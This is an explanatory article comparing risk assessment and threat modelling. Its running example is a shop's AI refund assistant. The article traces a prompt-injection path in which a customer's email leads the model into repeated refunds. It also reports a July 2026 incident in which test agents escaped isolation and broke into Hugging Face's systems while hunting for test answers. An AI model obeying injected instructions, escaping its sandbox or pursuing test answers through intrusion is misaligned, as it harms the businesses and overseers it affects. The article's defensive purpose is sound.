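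Suppose the shop has done this analysis and a similar attack on language models appears in the news. The security lead only needs to check whether customers can add to the model's training data, without reviewing the whole diagram again. If the supplier doesn't train on the shop's emails, customers can't add to the data that way, and the check takes a few minutes. The time saved matters because the catalogue of attacks grew by half in eight months.

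But the saving depends on the quality of the original analysis. If nobody wrote down that a customer can trigger one refund after another, comparing new attacks with the list will never reveal it. The Intel researchers applied their method to one system, which answers questions from a company's documents, and identified the filter around its language model as the weak point. They did not measure whether their method was faster or found more than a top-down analysis of the same system. They recommend combining the two approaches, which fits the Threat Modeling Manifesto's warning against too much attention to adversaries, assets or techniques.

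Microsoft recommends starting from assets for a different reason, which is that it forces a team to say what the system must never do. The shop's team agrees that, apart from return postage, the assistant must never pay back more than a customer has paid, but the diagram has already shown that nothing enforces this rule.

### From an email to a payment

A team can draw an attack tree to see how separate weaknesses combine. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. In his example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination or cut the safe open. Any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with "or". To overhear the combination, the burglar must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud, so the tree joins those steps with "and".

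The team can then estimate the cost of each branch and test a defence on paper. A defence can raise the attacker's minimum cost only as far as the cost of the next-cheapest attack. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the burglar's minimum cost would rise only to $60,000, because another method, presumably threats, would then be cheaper than bribery.

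For T6, the team follows a single attack path, the sequence of steps by which an attacker gets from an entry point to a harm:

1. A customer buys something cheap and receives a real order number.
2. The customer sends an email containing instructions meant for the model. The assistant software puts the email into the prompt, next to the shop's own instructions.
3. The model acts on the customer's text and requests a refund of $200.
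4. The refund tool finds that the order exists and that the amount is within the limit, so it passes the request on, and the payment system pays.
5. The model makes the same request again, either in the same conversation or when the customer sends another email. The $200 limit applies to each call and not to each customer, so the tool passes this request on too.

Ten calls would pay out $2,000, and nothing in the design would prevent more. The risk assessment covers how often this is likely to happen and how much it would cost the shop in a year.

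The team records T6 in the system the engineers use to track their work. Microsoft asks for such an entry to include the attacker, the preconditions, what the attacker does, and the consequences. The preconditions are easy to leave out, but here they will show a colleague reading the entry next year how few people are ruled out, since the attacker needs only an email account and one real order.

### What are we going to do about it?

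The attack needs all five steps, so blocking any one stops the repeated payments. The shop cannot block the first two without turning away customers. It can make the model less likely to act on a customer's instructions, but it cannot rule that out. The last two steps happen in ordinary software, where a rule gives the same result every time. David C likewise wants designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

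The team comes up with six candidate controls:

| ID | Control | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The refund tool adds up all refunds on an order and refuses to exceed the price paid | Staff must handle return postage themselves |
| C2 | The refund tool limits the total for each customer in a month | A fraudster can open several accounts |
| C3 | An employee approves any second refund to the same customer | Honest customers wait, and somebody has to do the work |
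| C4 | The assistant software marks the customer's text as untrusted before the model reads it | This makes the attack less likely to work but does not prevent it |
| C5 | The log links each refund to the email behind it, and staff get an alert when the tool refuses several requests | Some money may have gone before anybody reacts |
| C6 | The engineers remove the refund tool, and staff make all refunds | The shop loses much of the benefit of the assistant |

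David C passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from somebody, its powers should drop to those that person ought to have. If strangers shouldn't have access to refunds, a model that reads their emails shouldn't either, which points to C6. But customers do have a claim to their money back when goods arrive broken. C1 keeps the assistant's powers close to that claim, since nobody can extract more than the price of their own order. There is some residual risk, because a dishonest customer could still keep a working kettle and get the $35 back.

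C5 would help with both T3 and T6. It may also give early warning, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works, and David C points out that refused requests can reveal these attempts. David C advises against relying on a filter for suspicious phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a message.

Shostack allows the team to reduce a threat, eliminate it, as C6 would, accept it, or transfer it, for example to an insurer. For T5, the team proposes accepting an occasional slow afternoon. Government Security Group asks for each control's drawbacks and an estimate of what it would cost to build and maintain, for use in a risk assessment. The engineers write a rough number of days beside each control, but they can't approve the work because the service owner holds the budget.

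### Did we do a good job?

Shostack takes this to mean whether the work was both effective and efficient. A team can begin by checking mechanically whether it has a diagram, has found threats and has filed the fixes as tasks. Over time, it can see whether outside testers find fewer or less serious faults. The Threat Modeling Manifesto asks only whether the job was "good enough", which Shostack considers helpful for beginners but hard to judge over the long term.

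Microsoft does not consider a threat model complete until the team has created tasks for its findings and for building and testing the fixes. The controls on the shop's list need different kinds of test. An engineer can check C1 by sending requests to the refund tool without involving the model. The tool should refuse every excessive refund. C4 depends on the model's behaviour, so a tester would have to run many different emails many times and report how often the control works. The scripts Cunningham and Dotter describe for imitating prompt injection attacks on company chatbots could save some of this work.

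The engineers are the main users of the threat model, since its diagram and list of threats show them what to change and why. Testers can turn each threat into a test. Government Security Group recommends also sending the threat model to the staff who watch live systems for attacks, and to the service owner and others who decide how to treat security risks. It also recommends a review by somebody who was not in the workshops, who may question the team's assumptions.

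The shop will have to repeat the threat modelling when a design change affects security. The engineers already plan to let the assistant change delivery addresses. That would add an arrow to the diagram, from the assistant software to the order database, and give a stranger a new way to misdirect someone else's parcel by email.

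## Why do teams confuse the two?

The shop now has a risk register that marks refund fraud as accepted, and a threat model that lists refund fraud by email as one of six threats. A colleague who missed both discussions could reasonably ask why the shop did the same job twice. The table below shows how the jobs differ. It draws mainly on Government Security Group's two guides and TechTarget's trade press article *Risk assessment vs. threat modeling*.

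| | Risk assessment | Threat modelling |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Estimate how likely and how bad each harm is, and compare it with what the organisation will accept | Find how a design can fail or let an attacker in, and what would prevent it |
| **Scope** | Anything from one system to the whole organisation, including staff shortages and broken equipment | One system or part of it, with its entry points and flows of data |
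| **Audience** | Risk owners and senior managers | Engineers, testers and the staff who watch for attacks |
| **Timing** | At the start of a project, then at regular intervals and when circumstances change | During design and build, then whenever a change to the design affects security |
| **Output** | A risk register with ratings and owners | A diagram, a list of threats and a list of possible controls |
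| **Decision** | Whether to accept a risk or pay to reduce it | What to change in the design |
| **Question at the shop** | Can we bear the losses from refund fraud? | What stops the refund tool paying twice? |

Most teams learn about risk assessment and threat modelling from articles, official definitions and templates, many of which blur the difference. They never see the two compared side by side, as they are here.

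### The steps overlap

TechTarget says that risk assessments and threat modelling "both identify and rank threats", but with different goals. In its account, a risk assessor lists the organisation's information assets, looks for vulnerabilities and threats, and works out which matter most. A threat modeller sets the scope, looks for threats, ranks them and chooses what to do about each. The two can look alike partway through because both involve deciding which threats are worst.

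TechTarget's article distinguishes the two inconsistently. It says a risk assessment determines only whether the company needs countermeasures and threat modelling defines them, but it also says a risk assessment ends with senior managers carrying out a plan to reduce the risks. The four choices it gives a threat modeller (avoid, transfer, reduce or accept) are also the ones a risk owner has. A more useful distinction in the article is that a risk assessment does not explore how an attack would happen. This fits the shop's first estimate, which the service owner made without considering how an email reaches the refund tool.

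It is also unclear which exercise should estimate likelihood. Government Security Group's guide to risk assessment assumes that the team has already identified how likely each threat event is "by performing threat modelling", but its guide to threat modelling has no step for doing so. A team that follows both could therefore start its risk assessment without the estimate. It can still make one later, in a workshop where the guide has the team ask the same questions a threat modeller would: how easily an attacker could discover each vulnerability, and how much time and skill an attack would take.

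Lists of methods add to the confusion. TechTarget's list of popular threat modelling methods includes both STRIDE and DREAD. STRIDE helps a team find threats, while DREAD scores threats the team has already found on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A team that chose only DREAD would still need a way to find threats.

### Official definitions put one inside the other

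The NIST draft *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) defines data-centric system threat modelling as "a form of risk assessment". NIST said in January 2025 that it planned to finalise the guide, but in May 2026 its website still listed only the initial public draft.

NIST also gives a broader version of the definition in its online glossary, under *threat modeling*, which covers applications, computers and whole environments as well as data. The entry cites NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of controls that, unlike that draft, is final. A team that calls its threat model a risk assessment can therefore point to a current NIST publication.

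In one of its definitions, NIST also describes risk assessment as a process that "incorporates threat and vulnerability analyses". This is easier to defend than calling threat modelling a form of risk assessment, because a threat model can be part of a risk assessment without being one itself. The shop's threat model, for example, cannot replace a risk assessment because it has no estimate of yearly losses to compare with the board's limit.

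Some organisations treat threat modelling as one part of risk assessment. The Government of British Columbia lets its risk assessors start from a standard set of controls and switch to threat modelling where those controls might miss something about a particular system. *Continuous risk assessment in secure DevOps* (2024) describes an organisation that made threat modelling a step in a continuous risk assessment, using data flow diagrams, attack trees and STRIDE. Neither organisation is confusing the two, as long as its staff remember that risk assessment has other steps.

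The word "threat" also causes confusion. NIST's glossary has more than twenty definitions of it, collected from NIST's own and other government publications. Most describe an event or circumstance that could do harm, but one is "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring". Anyone who uses the word that way will think a list of threats already covers likelihood, which is half of a risk assessment. Another definition describes a threat as "a negative risk".

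The term "threat assessment" is no clearer. *Threat assessment* in OWASP SAMM, a scheme for judging how well an organisation builds secure software, covers both threat modelling and rating the likelihood and impact of attacks on an application. Government Security Group uses the term for an earlier step, studying attackers' motives and abilities. Two people could therefore agree to do a threat assessment and then do different jobs. Many writers on AI also use "risk modelling" and "threat modelling" interchangeably, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

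Security specialists have argued about these terms for almost twenty years. TaoSecurity's blog post *Threat Model vs Attack Model* (2007) objected that what Microsoft called threat modelling was really risk analysis. It defined a threat as an attacker, and said a threat model should cover whether the attacker exists, what they can do, what they have done before, what they want and whom they target. Few organisations outside the police and the intelligence services know these things, so the post advised most organisations to study attacks instead. By that standard, the shop's T1 to T6 are a list of attacks.

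Microsoft's staff also disagreed about how threat modelling relates to risk assessment. In *Threat Management the bigger picture*, a Microsoft blog post from about 2008, one employee asks why anybody still calls the work threat modelling if the aim is to measure risk. Another counts five steps, from valuing assets to choosing countermeasures, and concludes that threat modelling covers all of risk assessment and risk management. That view had some basis, because the team's threat modelling software let users assign a risk to each threat and decide whether to accept it.

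The post describes threat modelling as only a part of risk assessment, and gives the example of an investment firm that worries about a fall in share prices. The firm can estimate the risk and decide whether to hold the shares, but there is no attacker to stop and no weakness it can repair. The example shows that some risk assessments don't need a threat model, but not where one exercise ends and the other begins when both deal with the same system, as they do at the shop.

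### Templates mix the outputs

A team in a hurry is more likely to copy a template than to look up a definition, and a template can use the wrong label. The example threat model that the Government Cyber Unit updated in March 2026 ends with a table under the heading "Risk register". The table gives each of the fourteen threats a STRIDE type, a vulnerability and a mitigation, but no likelihood, impact or owner. Government Security Group's guide to risk assessment describes a risk register as a prioritised summary with timelines and responsibilities, none of which the table contains. The table's caption, "Threats, vulnerabilities and mitigations", is more accurate than the heading.

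Government Security Group's guide has a sample register entry for the same invented grants service. It covers nearly the same event as the fourth threat in the Government Cyber Unit's table, so a reader can compare them directly:

| Field | "Risk register" in the example threat model | Sample entry in the risk assessment guide |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 4 | 007 |
| Event | A user uploads malware | A cyber criminal uploads a document containing malicious code |
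| Type | Tampering | Tampering |
| Vulnerability | Weak or missing filters and malware scans; irregular updates | Not given |
| Mitigation | Inspection at the firewall; up-to-date malware scans | Not given |
| Impact | Not given | 3 (moderate) |
| Likelihood | Not given | 4 (probable) |
| Severity | Not given | 12 (medium) |
| Accountable | Not given | Senior responsible owner |
| Risk owner | Not given | Information asset owner |

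The middle column gives an engineer enough to start work, but not enough to tell whether malware matters more than the other thirteen threats. A manager could rank the entry on the right against other risks, but would have to ask what work there was to fund.

The missing ratings matter most when one possible fix would take much longer to set up than another. One of the fourteen threats is that somebody changes the bank account that receives a grant. The Government Cyber Unit proposes two controls. Requiring applicants to make a support request to change their bank details would take several days to set up, while checking that the account matches the organisation would take several months. Whether the second is worth adding depends on how much grant money could go to the wrong account and how often, and the "Risk register" has no column for either.

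The example is set in a department for AI, but the grants service is an ordinary web application and none of the fourteen threats involves a language model, so the example is less useful to AI teams than its setting suggests.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) mixes the two in the opposite direction, by putting the ratings inside the threat model. Under its July 2025 standard, *Threat modelling*, each threat model must contain eight items, including a data flow diagram, a STRIDE analysis, a plan for testing the controls and a "risk assessment" that rates impact and likelihood. The standard applies to all of the agency's systems, however small. Teams must repeat the threat modelling at least once a year and update the threat model within 30 days of a significant change.

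This has a practical advantage over the Government Cyber Unit's template, because an engineer can see the rating, the threat and the control in one place. But the list reduces a risk assessment to two ratings for each threat and doesn't compare them with the level of risk the organisation will accept. The organisation can make that comparison elsewhere, but a team that has ticked off "risk assessment" may not realise that someone still has to make it.

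If the shop had followed the same standard, the security lead and the engineers would have had to rate T6 during their two hours at the whiteboard. They know that the refund tool will pay the same customer repeatedly, so they can say more about likelihood than the service owner could when making the first estimate. But if they have never seen the board's limit, they cannot say whether the likely losses are acceptable. They might reasonably write "high", and the service owner would still have to find out what that meant in dollars.

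### When is one session enough?

Some practitioners think the distinction between risk assessment and threat modelling matters very little. Shostack argued for keeping the two apart in a Shostack + Friends Blog post, *Risk Management and Threat Modeling*, and asked other practitioners for their views in a forum thread, *Threat modeling and risk management*. One replied that they run both as a single session at the start of the work, where the whole team discusses what could go wrong and what to do about it. In their experience, the main difference is how the document looks. They also run sessions of threat modelling alone, depending on whether the team needs a drawing.

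The same practitioner had spent little time arguing over whether to accept or reduce a risk, and attributed this to luck or inexperience. Where they work, nobody asks how critical a problem is until it needs an emergency fix. Joint sessions do no harm there because the people who will do the work attend and nobody disputes the cost.

The UK Department for Education's *Performing threat modelling* asks teams to invite the senior responsible owner or service owner to the workshop as well. At the shop, such a workshop could have settled C1, the rule that refunds on an order cannot exceed the price paid. The engineers would have said how many days the rule would take to implement, and the service owner would have said whether staff could handle return postage by hand. A separate risk assessment would take more effort than it saved for a decision that simple.

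Shostack separates the two because he thinks most threats don't need a rating. Engineers design a bridge to carry the loads they expect, with a margin, without first calculating the risk of each way it could fall down. He wants software teams to fix most threats the same way, as part of good engineering, and keep formal risk work for hard decisions and for threats that engineering can't fully remove. Prompt injection is one of those threats, but a team can simply fix the missing limit on total refunds.

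Another participant in the thread doubted that a team can do without ratings. They argued that if nobody assesses the risks, everything starts to look critical. The team then proposes more work than it can do and leaves much of it undone, so the system stays insecure. Shostack replied that companies already have this problem, even with risk management, and asked which threats the critic would accept as unimportant. The critic listed threats that are unlikely, threats that do little harm and threats that existing defences cover. As an example of unlikely threats, the critic said that some students, when asked what could ruin a day at the beach, suggest a shark or a tsunami, but people sensibly go anyway.

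The critic is right that a threat modelling session involves some estimating. The shop's team made an estimate when they proposed accepting an occasional slow afternoon under T5, though they didn't call it a risk assessment. A rough judgement like that is good enough when being wrong would do little harm and the person affected has agreed to accept that harm.

Joint sessions are less reliable when the people giving the ratings have a stake in the result. One participant complained that separating engineering from risk builds silos. Shostack answered that many organisations want that separation, because people who set risk numbers may manipulate them. An engineer can call a threat unlikely to avoid spending three weeks on a fix, and a security lead who wants the fix can call it critical. The practitioner who runs joint sessions prefers labels such as "high" and "critical" to numbers, partly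 because they make it possible to raise a task's priority without much explanation. Raising priorities this way may get good fixes built, but a service owner who later relies on those labels to divide a budget will be misled.

A single session also fails when the decision affects more than the system. If the shop removed the refund tool, as C6 proposes, staff would have to make every refund. The service owner would need to compare the staff's wages with the expected fraud and with everything else the department wants to buy. The engineers cannot make that comparison during the session.

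## What if the harm has no attacker?

Suppose a customer emails the shop to ask whether it is normal for her new kettle to smell of burning. The assistant replies that new heating elements often smell for a few days and that she can keep using the kettle. But this kettle has a wiring fault, and a week later it catches fire. The customer was honest, her email contained no hidden instructions, and the assistant never used the refund tool.

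None of the six threats on the shop's list covers this. Most of STRIDE's categories describe something a person does to a system, such as tampering with its data, but here the system harmed a person outside it. The group at the whiteboard was also unlikely to think of it, because nobody had invited the returns staff, who know which kettles come back with scorch marks.

The service owner had a better chance of anticipating the fire, since NIST's procedure covers errors and accidents as well as attacks and lets an assessor start from the harm. But the shop's first risk assessment set out to estimate refund fraud, so a fire was outside its scope. Shostack's wallet card includes a question about what happens when a model's output is false, but the team was thinking about refunds when it went through the card.

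### Harm to the system and harm from the system

Khlaaf's complaint about loose terminology is about this kind of gap. She uses "hazard" and "risk" much as they apply to the hotel pool, but keeps "threat" for security, where it means an undesirable event that could affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Her example of a hazard is a language model whose text encodes bias, so that it treats some groups worse than others even if nobody attacks it. The hazard becomes a risk once an assessor rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", which on her scale means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

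The terms "hazard" and "threat" are also associated with different methods. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security specialists protect the system from its surroundings, often from an adversary. Threat modelling comes from security, and Khlaaf argues that it is poorly suited to measuring the harms an AI system itself might cause. She would make it part of a broader safety assessment, because a threat can be one kind of hazard. A writer who calls every hazard a threat is likely to choose threat modelling for a safety problem.

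Khlaaf wrote the paper in March 2023, though it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2026. The systems she names are chatbots and image generators, not agents that can spend money. Agents blur her distinction somewhat, though the kettle case still falls clearly on one side. In the shop's T4, a stranger's email manipulates the assistant (harm to the system), which then sends a customer's address to somebody else (harm from the system).

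She also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended. A self-driving car can meet the requirement to move into the correct lane for a turn and still force another driver to brake hard. It therefore needs a separate safety requirement, which in her example forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would make other road users brake, speed up or swerve beyond a set limit. The assistant's reply about the kettle likewise met the shop engineers' requirement for prompt, polite answers, but that did not make it safe.

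Her remedy, also borrowed from self-driving cars, is to define the conditions in which a system is designed to work, called its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf thinks the lack of such limits makes risk assessment intractable, because there are too many possible uses to examine. The shop can easily set limits by having the assistant handle orders, deliveries and refunds while staff handle anything about product safety. Software must then enforce the limit, since the model will answer a question about wiring as readily as one about postage. Khlaaf does not say how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, so the service owner could not use her method alone to judge how much the kettle matters.

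### Does threat modelling need an attacker?

Microsoft would widen the threat model to cover "accidental misuse", and describes three common patterns. People overestimate the system and treat its output as expert judgement, use the system for something its designers did not plan for, or accept a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to spot. The kettle customer did all three in one email. Microsoft also counts users' safety and trust among the assets a team should protect, which would give the shop's team a reason to ask about kettles even though no money was at stake.

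The research organisation SaferAI prefers to call the wider activity "risk modelling". In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use the term for two tasks combined, building scenarios that trace each causal step from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They argue that both are needed, because estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risks and scenarios alone can't support a decision about trade-offs. The shop has done the two tasks separately. It produced its first figure for refund fraud without a scenario, and it has traced an attack path for T6 without estimating the likelihood or severity.

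In this scheme, threat modelling is the sub-category of risk modelling in which the path to harm usually includes an adversary who intends the harm. According to a footnote, other sources, including NIST, also count threats without an adversary, so part of the disagreement is only about terminology. But there is good reason to handle adversaries separately, because they learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing attacker who uses the first hundred failures to improve the next attempt. A model that treats every attempt as an independent repeat of the last will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual success.

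A kettle can't learn to get round a safeguard and an honest customer doesn't try to, so a tester's count of wrong answers is a better guide to future accidents than to future attacks, at least until somebody changes the model or its instructions. A filter for certain phrases, which David C advises against relying on to stop attackers, is also more useful against accidents. A filter that sends every email containing "burning", "smoke" or "shock" to a member of staff would miss some reports, but a worried customer has no reason to avoid those words.

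The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't settle whether threat modelling covers harm with no attacker, because it defines the term in two ways. One table describes threat modelling as a way of identifying "threats and vulnerabilities to a system", which would leave out the kettle. The text nearby describes it as mapping how AI-related risks may materialise, which would include the kettle. The report divides risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. It lists threat modelling as one of seven example methods for identifying risks, alongside forecasting and bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report faults. It puts risk matrices under analysis and evaluation, and risk registers under governance.

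A team can use either definition if someone is assigned to look for accidents. Otherwise, the security lead may assume the risk assessment covers them, while the service owner assumes the threat model does. Microsoft's wider scope would fix that at the shop if someone from returns came to the meeting, but it would also add more to cover in a session that already took two hours.

### Probabilistic risk assessment, step by step

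Safety engineers already use probabilistic risk assessment to link scenarios to estimates. In a nuclear power station, for example, they work out which sequences of events could damage the reactor core and how probable each sequence is. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a workbook for assessing general-purpose AI systems. The workbook is designed with harms to whole societies in mind, but its steps also work for everyday products such as a kettle.

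The assessor first looks for hazards under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it can reach (such as its tools and the data it receives), and what it affects (people, society or the natural world). The assessor then imagines each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. This is meant to stop people from listing only the dangers they have already read about.

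At this stage, Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to look for incompetence hazards, where a system fails at something people want, and competence hazards, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Bad advice from the assistant about a kettle is an incompetence hazard. It would be a competence hazard if the assistant became so persuasive that it talked customers out of refunds they were owed. Nothing would then look like a fault, and the shop's accounts would improve. They expect competence hazards to cause the larger harms, and consider them harder to assess because ordinary tests are designed to find failures.

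Next, the assessor traces the path from the hazard to the harm. An event tree works forwards from one event and branches at each point where a safeguard might work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the harm to what would have had to happen first. It resembles Schneier's attack tree, except that the harm at the top doesn't have to be anyone's goal.

The assessor then estimates each step. For misuse, Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified formula:

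P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given the misuse)

The same arithmetic works without misuse. With invented figures, and the shop's 480,000 conversations a year, the kettle scenario might look like this:

| Step | Estimate | Expected number a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer reports a dangerous electrical fault | 1 in 2,000 conversations | 240 | Sample of old emails |
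| The assistant says the product is safe | 1 in 100 of those reports | 2.4 | Engineers' guess |
| The customer keeps using it | 1 in 2 of those customers | 1.2 | Returns staff's guess |
| The product starts a fire | 1 in 100 of those products | 0.012 | Supplier's records |

The result is roughly a one in 80 chance of a fire in any year. Each figure after the first depends on the steps before it. Perhaps only one customer in ten would normally keep using a kettle that smells of burning, but the assistant has just told these customers that it is safe. An assessor who used one in ten would make the final estimate five times too low.

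Assessors using the workbook choose from nine bands of likelihood, most of them covering at least a factor of ten, and six levels of severity. The highest likelihood band runs from even odds to one in ten, and the lowest is for events rarer than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues think it is more honest to use broad bands than exact figures for events with no history.

Assessors must also record their reasoning for each path, including the main steps, their assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, known uncertainties, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. At the shop, the assessor would note that the second row is a guess. If the assistant wrongly reassures one customer in ten instead of one in a hundred, the chance of a fire rises to about one in nine a year and moves into the top band.

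The second row is therefore the one to test. An engineer can send the assistant a thousand invented fault reports and count the dangerous replies, without waiting for a real fire. If the service owner had asked only for the overall chance of a fire, nobody would have known which part of the answer to check first.

When several people assess a system, they estimate the risks separately, compare their reasons where they differ widely, and use the highest estimate that survives the discussion. The summary also shows the highest risk under each heading instead of an average, so that trivial risks don't hide a serious one. Both practices push the results upwards. A service owner who compared these results with mid-range estimates for late deliveries and postage would spend too much on the assistant. The workbook also uses a matrix to convert severity and likelihood into a risk level, so some of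 the dispute over risk scores applies to it.

Wisakanto and colleagues describe an early spreadsheet version that was in its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked how it breaks up scenarios and records uncertainty, but their approval doesn't show that its estimates are accurate. The harder problem is that an estimate covers only the paths somebody has thought of. Engineers know most of the ways a pump can fail, but Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can generate new failure paths that don't appear on any diagram.

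### How developers use threat models

A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a shop, a hospital or a criminal will use it. Its threat model therefore starts from a severe harm, rather than a diagram of one system, and sets out how the AI model might contribute to that harm. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the common threat models among major developers involve their products helping to build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. The last of these does not require an attacker.

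The threat model helps a developer choose what to test. If an attack would normally fail because the attacker lacks some expertise, the developer can test whether the model supplies it. The developer's safety framework, a document that some laws now require, sets out how to respond to the result. Much of a typical framework consists of "if-then commitments", which tie a level of capability to a response. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer would tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time.

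Only some frameworks include harms without an attacker. The table covers five of the framework versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed in February 2026. Developers revise these documents often, so later versions may differ. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Framework | Risks that usually involve an attacker | Risks that need no attacker |
|---|---|---|
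| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity | AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | CBRN weapons; cyber operations (under assessment) | AI that does AI research on its own |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | AI that does machine learning research; misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend |
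| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Cybersecurity; biological risks | None listed |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons | Loss of control |

OpenAI's version required the company to halt development at the "critical" level until its safeguards met the standard for that level, and Meta said in its version that it would stop development. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, either because an early warning test had raised an alert or because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

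These thresholds probably don't measure risk. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability is a source of risk, and that a test score should go into a risk model, not replace it. A high score for hacking shows that a model could help an attacker, but not how many attackers would use it, whom they would target or how much damage they would do. Developers could reply that the missing figures would be largely guesswork, and that they can at least test a capability before release.

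Wisakanto and colleagues also note that tests can miss capabilities, so the results give only a lower limit on what a model can do. They criticise the frameworks for relying on narrow threat models, which focus on misuse and a few technical capabilities and neglect what happens when several systems interact.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. It ran the models as agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

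Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion. It had announced the previous week that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its later technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

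The event is hard to classify by whether anyone intended the harm. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the agents were trying to pass a test, not do damage. By Touzet and colleagues' definition, OpenAI would have needed the kind of risk modelling that assumes no adversary. Hugging Face needed an ordinary threat model, because the intrusion affected its systems as a human attacker's would have. Khlaaf's distinction works better here because it separates harm that a system does to its surroundings from harm that the surroundings do to the system. OpenAI faced the first kind and Hugging Face the second.

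OpenAI isolated the tests because it knew a model might reach the internet, but it overestimated how well the isolation would hold against these models. A team can therefore list the right source of danger in its threat model and still underestimate what that source can do. OpenAI drew a similar lesson for other organisations, saying they should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. It added that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that somebody assessing each weakness separately may not see. Such paths may therefore be missing from a risk register that has one row for each weakness.

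These were highly capable models, one of them a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and they were running without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer-service assistant will do something similar, but it still gives good reason to list the system itself as a possible source of harm, alongside attackers, careless staff and faulty equipment.

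The shop's diagram shows the language model only as something an attacker might manipulate. The security lead can also mark it as a possible source of threats and ask what harm it could do with each of its tools if no customer were trying to trick it. It might misread an order and refund $200 for a $35 kettle. If instructed to leave every customer satisfied, it might pay angry customers money they were not owed. C1, the cap on total refunds per order, would limit the loss in both cases.

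## Which should come first?

The shop did its risk assessment first. The service owner accepted refund fraud as a loss of about $1,500 a year, and the engineers explained only later that the refund tool would pay the same customer repeatedly. If threat modelling had come first, the owner would have known this before deciding. But the shop also runs a website, a stock system and a payroll, and somebody had to choose the assistant over these for the two-hour whiteboard session. That choice requires at least a rough idea of what each system could cost the business.

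### The case for the threat model

Government Security Group calls threat modelling "a precursor to carrying out a risk assessment". Its standard sentence for describing a risk has a blank for the vulnerability, which threat modelling helps to identify. The service owner filled that blank with "weak checks on claims" without having seen the design. After the whiteboard session, the owner could have written that the refund tool does not add up earlier refunds on an order. That description is specific enough to estimate the loss and fix the cause.

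Shostack takes a stronger position on the Shostack + Friends Blog, where he writes that threat modelling "always precedes and sometimes feeds into risk management". He defines a risk as a quantified threat, so the threat has to come first. He contrasts software with fire and flood, which a company knows about before it inspects anything. An insurer covers fire in general, not each coin wedged into a fuse box, and safety standards explain how bad wiring leads to a fire. A weakness in software may let attackers run their own programs, and the attackers then choose what to do. The shop's managers could list fire and flood for the warehouse from memory, but they would be unlikely to think of ten refunds from one email without studying the refund tool.

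Shostack says only "sometimes" because he would have engineers fix most threats without a formal estimate. Even in the hard cases, he doubts that executives base their decision on an estimate. They usually choose between two projects, rather than between a fix and nothing, and they care most about which one serves customers better. The cost of the engineering work and its predictability often matter more to them than the security risk. So before anybody gathers more data, it is worth asking whether a better estimate would change the decision.

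Part of this argument is true by definition. If a risk is a quantified threat, there can be no risk without a threat, but people can notice a threat without holding a threat modelling session. The shop's finance department already knew about refund fraud from its own records, though those records didn't show how the fraud would work against the assistant. Shostack's argument also starts with a team that already has a system to examine, so it is less help to a company with forty systems and one security lead.

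### The case for the business

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, set out five steps for threat modelling in a 2025 white paper:

1. Identify the business objectives and decide what the threat model will cover.
2. Map how the business works, including its suppliers, important assets and trust boundaries.
3. List the threats and rank them by likelihood and impact.
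4. Plan controls for the threats that exceed the organisation's risk appetite, and assign risk owners.
5. Review and test the result, then repeat.

ISACA wants senior executives involved from the first step. In its example, a bank that wants higher profits and compliance with privacy law first decides to protect its online banking platform and transaction data. It then draws a diagram of the AI system that detects fraud on the platform. ISACA says the number one mistake is applying threat modelling to everything at once, which can leave a team spending weeks on unusual cases while a basic login flaw stays open.

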